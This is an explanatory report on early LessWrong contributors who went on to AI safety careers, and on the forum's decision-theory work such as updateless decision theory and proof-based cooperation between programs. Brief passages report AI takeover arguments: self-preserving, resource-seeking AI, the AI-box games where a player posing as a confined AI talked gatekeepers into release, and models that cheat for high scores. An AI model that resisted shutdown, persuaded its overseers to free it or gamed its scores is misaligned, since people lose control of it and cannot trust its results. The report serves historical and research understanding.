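# Early LessWrong writers who went on to shape AI safety research and institutions

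## Who the writers were and what they joined

LessWrong is a public internet forum about human reasoning and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, opened it in February 2009 and added essays he had already published on a blog. Over the next four years or so, a small group of people wrote there regularly about probability, ethics, decision-making and what might happen if machines became more capable than people. Several of them went on to run research institutes, invent methods for training AI systems, direct large grants, advise governments or write for a wide audience. This report covers the careers of Wei Dai, Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman, Luke Muehlhauser, Stuart Armstrong, Anna Salamon and Scott Alexander.

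### From a group blog to a forum

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog that began in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors. They wrote about the errors people make in judgement and how to correct them. One of the earliest surviving lists of contributors, reproduced in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*, includes Shulman and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

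Yudkowsky was worried about AI, but he spent years writing about bias. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* traces this choice to SL4, a mailing list on superintelligent machines and related subjects that he had started around 2000. He grew frustrated with how his correspondents there reasoned, and he withdrew to work on AI safety directly. When that went more slowly than he had hoped, he decided to teach reasoning skills first and to find and train other researchers along the way. So recruitment was part of the plan before the forum had any users, including the members who later took AI safety jobs.

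Accounts of LessWrong's opening date differ by about a week. A test version went live on 26 February 2009, but ordinary members could only register and comment until Yudkowsky let them post on 5 March. This is why early March is the date given by the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. The software resembled Reddit's, with threaded comments and votes, so a stranger without credentials could answer Yudkowsky at length and other readers could vote the answer up the page. Some of the first users came from SL4. New discussion of AI was off limits at first, and newcomers met the subject mainly in Yudkowsky's older posts.

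Activity on LessWrong peaked between 2011 and 2013, at more than 15,000 page views a day. Then many of the core members stopped posting. Some had gone to work at organisations the community had produced, others had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and could now talk in person, and several of the best-known writers wanted their own blogs. Alexander started his, *Slate Star Codex*, on 13 February 2013. By 2015 activity on the forum had fallen to a fraction of its former level. It recovered after a new full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017.

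### The organisations around it

In 2009 very few institutions employed people to think about the dangers of advanced AI. The oldest was the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's first stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for a powerful AI whose goals are good for humanity. The institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

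Academics studied the same worries at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which opened at Oxford University in 2005 and closed in 2024. Their research covered threats to the long-term survival of civilisation, including AI.

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked in finance, started GiveWell in 2007 to work out which charities did the most good per dollar. Its early recommendations concerned global poverty and health. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that later grew out of GiveWell, became a main funder of AI safety and took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025.

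The field had little money and few funders. The investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were key funders before 2013. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon recalls feeling isolated from almost everyone, because the danger did not register with them, and greatly trusting the few others who worked on it.

### The argument that readers met there

Regular readers of the forum eventually encountered an argument with two main parts. The first is that a capable AI need not share human goals. Capability here means skill at finding actions that bring about a given result, and that skill doesn't determine which result the AI pursues. Bostrom's standard example, from a 2003 paper, is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it is capable enough, it turns everything within reach into paperclips, including whatever people need to live. It does this because their survival is not part of its goal,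 not because it bears them malice.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever their other goals. A machine can't achieve its goals once someone has switched it off, and more energy and materials help with almost any project. If Omohundro is right, even a machine with ordinary goals could come into conflict with people.

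The second part concerns speed. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all intellectual tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This rapid growth in AI capability, caused by AI systems improving AI systems, is called an intelligence explosion.

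Whether an explosion follows depends on how hard each improvement is compared with the one before. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns fit within two years. If each takes twice as long instead, the tenth alone takes 512 years. We can't tell from the argument alone which case is closer to the truth.

Together, the two parts make the order of work important. If machines improve slowly, people can notice a badly chosen goal and correct it, but if they improve very fast, the correction may come too late, so the builders need to have solved the problem of goals beforehand. Researchers now use the term alignment for the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Someone who rejects the explosion can still worry about goals, though with less urgency.

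Yudkowsky tried to show by experiment that keeping such a machine locked up was less safe than it sounded. In each game, he played a confined AI in a typed conversation, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could let it out. Two gatekeepers released him in 2002, and Shulman became the third in August 2005. Yudkowsky then lost two more games and stopped, as he recounted in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008). Five games in which a person played the machine are weak evidence about machines, but they do count against the assumption that a person who intends to keep an AI confined will always do so.

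Regular readers also had a serious alternative to Yudkowsky's view on the question he cared about most. In November and December 2008, he and Hanson debated the intelligence explosion at length on Overcoming Bias. Hanson expected progress to come from many improvements in many places, which competitors would copy and trade, and he doubted that one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. A year later, Dai added a page about the debate to the forum's wiki.

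The argument has lasted, with changes. In September 2026, Christiano warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and so set off an intelligence explosion (Anjaly Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). He granted that the evidence was uncertain and that the feedback would have to overcome diminishing returns and limits on computing power, which is the old question of how hard each step would be. His reason for expecting bad goals is more concrete than the paperclip example. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin 2026) points to training methods that produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build as fast as they can, but adds that no quantitative model supports any such estimate.

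### Seven writers

The seven were chosen because they posted steadily before about 2013, when the first generation of writers dispersed, and went on to have a lasting role in research, funding, an institution or public argument. Choosing people by how things turned out leaves out the far larger number who read or wrote on the same pages and then did something else, so the list cannot show how likely a forum regular was to end up in the field.

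| Writer | Forum name | First activity | Occupation then | First staff post in the field | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei Dai | Wei_Dai | April 2009 | Cryptographer and programmer | None; works independently | None; writes on LessWrong |
| Carl Shulman | CarlShulman | Overcoming Bias, soon after its 2006 launch | Law and finance | Research fellow, Singularity Institute | Adviser to Open Philanthropy (as of 2024) |
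| Anna Salamon | AnnaSalamon | 2009 | Researcher at the Singularity Institute | The same, from 2008 | President, Center for Applied Rationality |
| Scott Alexander | Yvain | 2009 | Medical student | None; became a psychiatrist | Writer of the blog *Astral Codex Ten* |
| Stuart Armstrong | Stuart_Armstrong | 2009 | Researcher in computational biochemistry | Research fellow, FHI, 2011 | Co-founder and chief technology officer, Aligned AI (undated listing) |
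| Paul Christiano | paulfchristiano | 2010 | Mathematics student | Alignment researcher, OpenAI, 2017 | Executive director, Alignment Research Center; OpenAI Foundation board member |
| Luke Muehlhauser | lukeprog | About 2010 | Atheist blogger | Singularity Institute, 2011 | Managing director, Coefficient Giving |

Dai had the longest history in online argument. From 1994 he wrote on the Cypherpunks mailing list, whose members wanted to use cryptography to protect privacy from governments and companies. In 1997 he joined the Extropians list, where people discussed how technology might extend human life and abilities. His best-known work from that period is b-money, a proposal for a digital currency that people could use under untraceable pseudonyms, without a bank or state to back it. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates it to about November 1998, and the paper that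 introduced Bitcoin later cited it.

Dai has recalled that a Vernor Vinge novel, which he read as a college freshman in 1994, left him worried about an AI takeover. He assumed that plenty of smarter people would work on the problem and went into cryptography. In May 2002 he started a thread on SL4 titled "supergoal stability", and in 2004 he started another on the Singularity Institute's direction. He was still exchanging tricks for speeding up encryption software on 6 April 2009, the day before he published his first LessWrong post, on a puzzle about rational choice. By August he had set out what became updateless decision theory.

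Shulman and Salamon had also turned to the subject before LessWrong opened. EA Forum's *Carl Shulman* lists a philosophy degree from Harvard, time at New York University's law school, and jobs at the law firm Reed Smith and the hedge fund Clarium Capital. It doesn't give dates for the jobs, so the table is vague about what he was doing in 2009. Salamon had studied mathematics and done machine learning research for NASA. According to her biography at CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, she left graduate school in philosophy in 2008 to work on AI risk with the Singularity Institute. In 2012 she co-founded CFAR, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques in workshops. She is now its president and chairs its board, and MIRI's *Anna Salamon* lists her as a director of MIRI.

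The remaining four were on the forum before they had any job in the field. Armstrong trained as a mathematician. According to the biography in the University of Saskatchewan's *Models of AI Safety*, he received a doctorate from Oxford in 2006 and held a fellowship in Vienna, where he specialised in geometry. He worked at InhibOx, a molecular research company, from 2008 and joined FHI in 2011. Foresight Institute's *Stuart Armstrong* lists his affiliation as Aligned AI, and AI Speakers Agency's *Dr. Stuart Armstrong* lists him as its co-founder and chief technology officer, but neither profile is dated, so his present position is less certain.

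Christiano was studying mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he began posting. He now has the most varied roles of the seven. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and the board's safety committee in September 2026. He also remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced AI models. However, Wiblin describes Christiano's main job as leading the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded in 2021 to study theoretical methods of alignment. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) calls him the Alignment Research Center's executive director.

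Muehlhauser had no technical job and no record in AI. He was known for *Common Sense Atheism*, a blog on the philosophy of religion. He was running the Singularity Institute within about a year of his first LessWrong posts. He joined what is now Coefficient Giving in 2015, and Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser* describes him as the head of its grantmaking on AI governance and international policy. Alexander, who posted as "Yvain", was training as a doctor. He never took a staff job in AI safety, and his influence has come through essays.

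### Others who took similar paths

Several other regulars have had comparable careers. Nate Soares, who came to the forum late, succeeded Muehlhauser as head of MIRI in 2015. Andrew Critch co-founded CFAR with Salamon, Julia Galef and Valentine Smith, according to EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. Jacob Steinhardt became a professor of statistics at the University of California, Berkeley. Katja Grace helped start AI Impacts, a project that studies when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do. Kaj Sotala co-wrote a survey of proposed responses to catastrophic AI risk with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

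## Decision theory worked out in posts and comments, 2009 to 2014

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and values. Philosophers had argued over its puzzles for about forty years when LessWrong opened. Several forum members took them up because they expected that somebody would one day write the decision rule of a very capable machine. Such a machine may face situations that people rarely do, because others can copy it, read its code and predict what it will do.

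The LessWrong writers started from Newcomb's problem. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly, sets two boxes in front of you. The clear box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if Omega predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if Omega predicted that you would take both. Under causal decision theory, you judge an act by its effects. Your choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so you take both and nearly always leave with $1,000. Under evidential decision theory, you judge an act by how well you would expect things to go if you learned that you had done it, so you take only the closed box and nearly always leave with $1 million.

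The evidential rule has a problem too. Suppose a brain lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and that smoking itself is harmless. An evidential decision-maker who would enjoy smoking still abstains, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, even though abstaining doesn't remove it.

### A bet after the coin has landed

Two weeks after posting opened to ordinary members, Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) added a harder case. Omega, which never lies, tells you it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails.

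Paying now costs $100 and brings you nothing. Before the toss, though, a person who would pay could expect 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 more than a person who would refuse. Nesov ruled out the usual other reasons to pay by specifying that the deal comes only once, so you have no reputation to protect, and that you heard of it too late to sign a contract binding you to pay. He also asked readers to assume that the coin landed the same way in nearly every parallel world, so that hardly any other version of you collects the prize.

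The post drew 299 comments, according to LessWrong's *counterfactual mugging*. One commenter invented an opposite character, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you expect to meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000. Paying is then better only while *p* is below about 33%. So whether to pay depends on how likely you think you are to meet each character, and someone who had never heard of either would have to guess.

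### Yudkowsky's unpublished theory

Yudkowsky had been referring for some time to a "timeless decision theory" without writing it up. In July 2009 his post *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* described where it failed. A participant in the Singularity Institute's summer project had asked whether any problem in Friendly AI could be separated out and handed to someone else. Yudkowsky usually answered no, but this theory was the one exception he could think of.

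He said the theory already handled Newcomb's problem, Parfit's hitchhiker and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Parfit's hitchhiker, you are dying in the desert, and a driver who is expert at reading faces will take you to town only if you are going to pay $100 on arrival. A causal decision-maker has no reason to pay once in town, so the driver, who can see this, leaves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two timeless agents would cooperate, because each can work out that the other is reasoning the same way and will reach the same answer.

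He could not solve the mugging problem. In his version, Omega asks for $1,000 and the prize is $1 million. He thought that a consistent agent must pay, because an agent that expected many such offers and could rewrite itself would become one that pays. But his theory started from what the agent knew, including that it had lost the toss. He wanted it to decide as if it did not know this, and he had no general rule for that.

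Two more of his unsolved problems involved more than one agent. In the first, which he got from Hanson, ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer the four outsiders an eighth each and keep a quarter each for themselves, so all six members of the new majority gain. Another group can break that deal in the same way, and so on without end. In the second, each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma wants to cooperate only if the opponent's cooperation depends on its own. Each player's condition then refers to the other's, and he could stop the regress only when the players were symmetrical.

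Readers complained that they could hardly help with a theory they had not seen. One compared the request to Einstein asking for help with black holes before he had published general relativity. Another pointed out that game theorists had long studied the pie problem, under the name "empty core", without finding a good solution.

### Dai's algorithm

About three weeks later, on 13 August 2009, Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* without waiting for the theory. He combined ideas from the forum with his own and asked readers to imagine themselves as an AI's decision algorithm.

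1. The AI has access to its own source code, *S*, and to a string of data, *X*, that contains all its memories and everything it has observed. It has to return an output, *Y*.
2. The AI's designers describe the world as a program that runs *S* somewhere inside it. If they are unsure which program the world is, they supply a list, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. They also supply a utility function, which scores the ways these programs might run.
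3. When *X* arrives, the AI finds the places where the programs call *S* with the input *X*. It also looks for computations that are logically tied to *S*, such as a predictor's model of it.
4. For each possible *Y*, the AI estimates how the programs would run if *S* returned *Y* on the input *X*. This gives a probability for every combination of histories, which Dai wrote as ⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩.
5. The AI multiplies the utility of each combination by its probability, adds up the results, and returns the *Y* with the highest total.

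In symbols, the AI picks the *Y* that maximises Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩) × U(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩).

An ordinary agent would first update on *X*, discarding the worlds that *X* rules out and raising the probabilities of the rest. Dai's algorithm leaves the original weights alone and uses *X* only to identify which calls to *S* its output will answer. A world in which the AI would have seen something else still counts if the output affects what happens there. Forum members came to call the proposal updateless decision theory (UDT).

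Dai applied it to the mugging, swapping the coin's faces so that heads is the bad result. The AI's balance starts at 100. On heads, the world program calls *S* with the input "heads" and subtracts 100 from the balance if *S* pays. On tails, the program runs Omega's prediction of what *S* would do on heads and adds 10,000 if the prediction is that *S* pays.

With a perfect predictor, an AI that pays ends with 0 on heads and 10,100 on tails, an average of 5,050. An AI that refuses ends with 100 either way. An AI using UDT therefore pays, even after receiving "heads", because the tails branch keeps its weight of one half and the same output of *S* determines what happens there.

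Paying can be the better choice even if Omega predicts only slightly better than chance. Let *q* be the chance that its prediction is right, whatever *S* does. Paying is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000*q*), or 50 + 5,000*q*. Refusing is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000(1 − *q*)), or 5,100 − 5,000*q*. Paying is worth more when 10,000*q* is more than 5,050, which means Omega must be right more than 50.5% of the time.

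| Chance that the prediction is right | Average balance if *S* pays | Average balance if *S* refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,550 | 2,600 |
| 50.5% | 2,575 | 2,575 |
| 60% | 3,050 | 2,100 |
| 100% | 5,050 | 100 |

At 50% accuracy, the prediction is no better than a guess, and the AI loses 50 on average by paying. The threshold is close to 50% because the prize is a hundred times the payment.

Dai's second example showed how an agent that never updates can still act as if it had learned from evidence. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, *S* must give the probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic rule scores the answer. If the first ball was red, the right answer for the second is 4/9. A Bayesian gets this by updating on the first ball, while *S* gets it because the world program calls *S* with the history "red" only in orders of drawing that begin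 with a red ball, and the second ball is also red in four-ninths of those. UDT and Bayesian updating agree here because an answer in one order of drawing doesn't affect the score in another. They disagree in the mugging, where the agent's choice in one branch affects its payoff in the other.

Yudkowsky replied six days later with the post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Dai had asked why he hadn't said earlier that his theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a calculation you could in principle carry out. Yudkowsky summarized the theory in one sentence: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". He illustrated it with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both computing 123 × 456. If you learn that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you know what the other shows, though no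 signal has passed between them. An agent and an accurate model of it are connected in the same way. He added that Nesov and Dai "may have solved" one of his open problems.

A commenter under that post described a case in which the timeless theory loses. Omega runs some timeless agents that can't modify themselves, and you submit one program to play against them. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5 points and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. Each of Omega's agents is equally likely to meet another timeless agent or your program. If your program is causal, a timeless agent expects 2.5 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates and your program gets 6, whereas a timeless program would have got 5. You therefore do better by submitting the causal program, whichever theory you follow yourself.

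Yudkowsky answered that his claim covered only problems in which the payoff depends on the decision and not on the algorithm behind it. He granted that which agent commits first was an open question. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) later argued that causal and evidential decision-makers would, given the option, choose to imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems. As the example shows, that class does not include every problem in which one program plays against others.

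Dai and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether two people's decisions are logically connected. Dai imagined two skilled programmers who each design an AI, knowing that the two machines will play a single Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's code. He thought the programmers' minds were not logically connected, so each should build a machine that defects. Yudkowsky replied that two people are already connected if they both ask themselves what the smart move is. Dai then described a programmer with a brain lesion that makes him choose defection but doesn't impair his skill. If everyone else's machines cooperate, this man "would take everyone else's lunch money". Dai came to accept that two people might cooperate but still thought it unlikely.

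### Two copies that must choose differently

In February 2010 Dai found a fault in his own algorithm. In his example, Omega tells you that it has copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

A person might simply decide that copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B. On the input "1", the original algorithm evaluates only what follows from *S*'s output for that input. If returning A implies that *S* also returns A for the input "2", then by symmetry B implies B, and every choice earns nothing. If A for one copy instead implies B for the other, both options look equally good, and the first copy may as well take A. The second copy reasons the same way and also takes A, so again they get nothing.

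In the repaired version, the AI initially sets *X* aside. It works out how the world programs would run under every possible rule from inputs to outputs, picks the best rule, and only then looks up what that rule prescribes for *X*. There are four rules here: both copies choose A, both choose B, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, or the reverse. The last two are equally good, but both copies run the same code, so they pick the same one and then act differently. LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* numbers the original version 1.0, and Dai called the repaired one UDT1.1.

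One commenter objected that the original version needed no repair, since an agent whose guesses about its copy happened to be right would choose correctly. That is true, but the agent would then need a way to make the right guesses, and Dai's algorithm didn't provide one. The repair also has a drawback, because the agent must compare more than a million rules even with only 20 possible inputs and two outputs.

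Dai had hoped that the logical connections between agents' decisions would lead to a fair outcome even when the agents had different code and preferences. He became pessimistic about this because those connections had failed here to coordinate even two identical agents with the same goal. If Omega labels two agents with different programs with a spade and a club, the agents may not even put the labels in the same order.

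### Sleeping Beauty's coupon

Armstrong applied the same approach to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about locating oneself in the world. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of the day with a drug, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake and has learnt nothing new. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because one of the three possible awakenings follows heads and she can't tell them apart.

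In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) set aside what probability Sleeping Beauty should assign to the coin toss and asked what she should do. Each time she wakes, the experimenters offer her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails, and the problem is to find the most she should pay for it.

The price she should pay depends on whom she cares about. If she adds up the winnings of all her awakenings, then at a price of £*x* she loses *x* once on heads and gains 1 − *x* twice on tails. Her expected gain is 0.5 × (−*x*) + 0.5 × 2(1 − *x*), or 1 − 1.5*x*, so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she instead averages over her awakenings, her gain on tails counts only once, the expected gain is 0.5 − *x*, and she should buy only below £1/2. Two Beauties who agree about the coin and the rest of the experiment can therefore bet differently, the first like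 a thirder and the second like a halfer.

Selfish Beauties also differ in how much they will pay. One who values only the particular body she occupies pays up to £2/3, and one who values whichever single version of her exists after heads pays up to £1/2. A Beauty who averages over everyone in the world, not only her own awakenings, pays up to an amount in between. With ten other people, her limit is about 65 pence, and it approaches £2/3 as the population grows.

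This is Dai's method, since Beauty picks the rule that looks best from outside the experiment, using only the coin's probability. Armstrong described his theory as the anthropic version of UDT, where "anthropic" refers to reasoning from the fact of one's own existence. He extended it to non-identical agents using what he called a self-confirming linking, a belief about how two agents' decisions are related that comes true if both hold it. One such belief is "We will both choose the same", but "We will choose opposite ways" does not qualify, because two similar agents who believed it would make the same choice.

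Armstrong applied the theory to the Doomsday argument, according to which being born so early in human history is evidence that history will be short. He concluded that there is no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary evidence warrants. But he presented the theory as a way to secure certain gains, not as the correct account of rational choice, and he assumed that agents with different interests have an agreed way to divide their gains. A year earlier, Dai had run into the same problem of how such agents would divide what they gain.

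### Programs that cooperate by proof

The regress that Yudkowsky could not stop in 2009 has a solution if the players can read each other's source code. Economists had already studied this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, usually with the example of a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate and no opponent can exploit them, but even a trivial difference in code prevents cooperation. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a single comment added to one copy, which is enough to make the unmodified copy defect.

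If two programs each run the other's code to predict what it will do, neither will ever finish. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used proof instead. Their program FairBot searches for a proof, in the standard formal system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

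When two FairBots meet, both cooperate. This is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so it seems that they might wait for each other forever and both defect. Vladimir Slepnev, another forum member, first proved that they cooperate, in an unpublished draft. The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" for some statement, then by Löb's theorem it can also prove the statement itself. A consistent system can therefore prove that implication only for statements it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because one would expect the system to be able to prove the implication for every statement, including false ones.

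In the proof, let A stand for "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B for "the second cooperates with the first".

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true.
2. If B is provable, the first FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so A is true.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then each of them is provable separately, so both are true.
4. The formal system can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, because they follow from the two programs' code. It therefore proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B".
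5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B", and both programs cooperate.

The result depends on FairBot searching for a proof of cooperation. Two copies of a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection would both defect, by the same five steps. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different programming languages and somewhat different formal systems.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues regarded this as a fault, and explained why with a joke about the common cold. The virus in a sense cooperates with you, because it could mutate into something that puts you in hospital but almost never does. You still have no obligation to return the favour by infecting your friends.

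Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test. PrudentBot has to run this test in a slightly stronger system, which adds the assumption that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. Proving that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that no proof of DefectBot's cooperation exists, and a consistent system of arithmetic can't prove this about itself. Without the stronger system, PrudentBot could not cooperate with its own copy.

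| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against an exact copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical-code program | It defects and CooperateBot cooperates | Both defect | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| FairBot | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| PrudentBot | It defects and CooperateBot cooperates | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

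No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with everything except that program. Barasz and colleagues answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Real players do not exchange source code with perfect reliability, and the search for a proof might take impossibly long. In games with several acceptable outcomes, programs of this kind still have to bargain over which one to aim for, so Yudkowsky's problem of how to divide a pie remained unsolved.

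The paper's history shows how closely the forum and the institute were connected by then. Yudkowsky, Christiano and their co-authors developed it at a MIRI research workshop in April 2013. They thanked Dai, Armstrong, Nesov and Critch, along with LessWrong readers who had commented on a draft. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists a version the authors presented at a workshop of AAAI-14, an academic AI conference.

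Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that can search only proofs of limited length, which brings the result closer to software that someone could run. The FairBot argument was still in use in December 2025, when *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* included it in an analysis of programs that respond to each other's code.

### Functional decision theory and Schwarz's objection

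In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published functional decision theory (FDT), which built on timeless decision theory. An agent that follows FDT treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function. It chooses the output that would have the best results, given that anything else computing the same function will produce the same output. In Newcomb's problem, Omega's model of you computes your function, so if the output is "take only the closed box", that box is full.

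FDT and UDT agree on most of the standard puzzles, but they differ in how the agent works out the consequences of each output. For FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares used a causal diagram in which the function is one node, and the agent imagines setting that node directly. According to Soares in LessWrong's entry on UDT, Dai did not endorse this. He wanted a method closer to evidential reasoning, in which the agent treats its output as one more uncertain fact about mathematics and conditions on it.

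The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raised a more basic objection, that a policy can do well overall even if not every act it prescribes is rational. In the mugging, you know that you have lost the coin toss, so keeping the $100 leaves you $100 richer and has no other consequence. It may well have been good for you to be the sort of person who pays, but regretting that you aren't doesn't give you a reason to pay. The same answer works against the complaint that causal decision-makers end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. Omega offers them worse options because of how they reason, and they then choose the best option available.

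The best reply considers the choice from the designer's position. A programmer who writes *S* chooses a rule rather than single acts, and the machine then follows it. If paying is the rule with the best expected result, she has no reason to install another, and it would be strange to call the machine irrational for following the rule a rational designer would choose. Yudkowsky had this in mind in 2009 when he asked for an agent that would never need to bind itself against its own later reasoning.

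This is a good reason to build such a machine, but a weaker one for someone who has already seen the coin, and it does not apply to every designer. In the comments on Dai's 2009 post, readers considered a designer who follows causal decision theory and builds an AI after Omega has made its prediction. Dai agreed that this AI would not pay, since nothing the designer writes can now cause Omega to give more. A causal decision-maker who can rewrite itself therefore becomes an agent that takes account only of the predictions it can still influence, rather than an updateless one.

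Schwarz's objection is also hardest to answer when the benefit goes to other possible selves, as in counterfactual mugging, because the person who pays never receives it. LessWrong's page on the mugging distinguishes such cases from Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, where the agent who follows the better policy collects the benefit. In cases like the mugging, whether to pay depends on how much you care about what would have happened to you, and expected utility alone can't settle that.

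You may be able to pay without giving up causal reasoning. If Omega predicts you by running a copy of you, you might be the copy, and a copy that pays causes the real you to receive $10,000. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether causal decision theory, combined with suitable beliefs about where one is in the situation, can recommend the policy that looked best in advance. The approach is less natural when the predictor reasons about the agent without running a copy.

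### The problems that Dai left open

Dai pointed out two problems in his 2009 post, and both remain unsolved. The first is logical uncertainty. His algorithm relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to assign probabilities to mathematical facts the AI has not worked out, such as what a predictor's program will return. He did not say how to build it. In 2016 MIRI researchers published logical induction, a method that assigns such probabilities and improves them as it runs, but it is far too slow for practical use. Logical induction also does not settle what the AI should assume would happen if it gave an output that it can prove it will not give.

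Forum members found a version of Newcomb's problem in which even UDT1.1 loses. The AI has more computing power than the predictor, so the predictor can't run the AI's code in full. Instead, it reasons that the AI is strong enough to work out the prediction and will then take both boxes. The predictor therefore leaves the closed box empty. The AI works out the prediction, finds that the box is empty, and takes both. UDT1.1 does not update on what it observes, but it does in effect update on what it calculates, and nobody has found a generally accepted rule for when it shouldn't.

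The second gap is in translating preferences. In the mugging, the utility function is just the balance of an account. For a real AI, somebody has to turn what people care about into a score for every way that the program describing the universe might run. A commenter under the post explained why this is difficult. Computers may one day be able to work out what would satisfy human preferences, but people can't write those preferences down in a form a computer could use, because the full statement is too large and they don't know most of it.

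Better decision theory does not help with this problem, since even Bostrom's hypothetical paperclip-making AI could have a perfect decision theory. Dai returned to the problem years later when he objected to amplification, Christiano's proposal to train an AI to imitate a person who has help from many copies of the current AI.

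## Forum members take over the Singularity Institute, 2008 to 2015

In 2009 the Singularity Institute began inviting LessWrong members to live and work with its staff for weeks at a time. By the end of 2011 a member who had arrived as an intern was running the organisation, and in 2015 another member succeeded him. In between, a critic publicly challenged the institute's ideas and management at length. The director accepted most of the criticism of management but disputed most of the rest.

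### The visiting fellows

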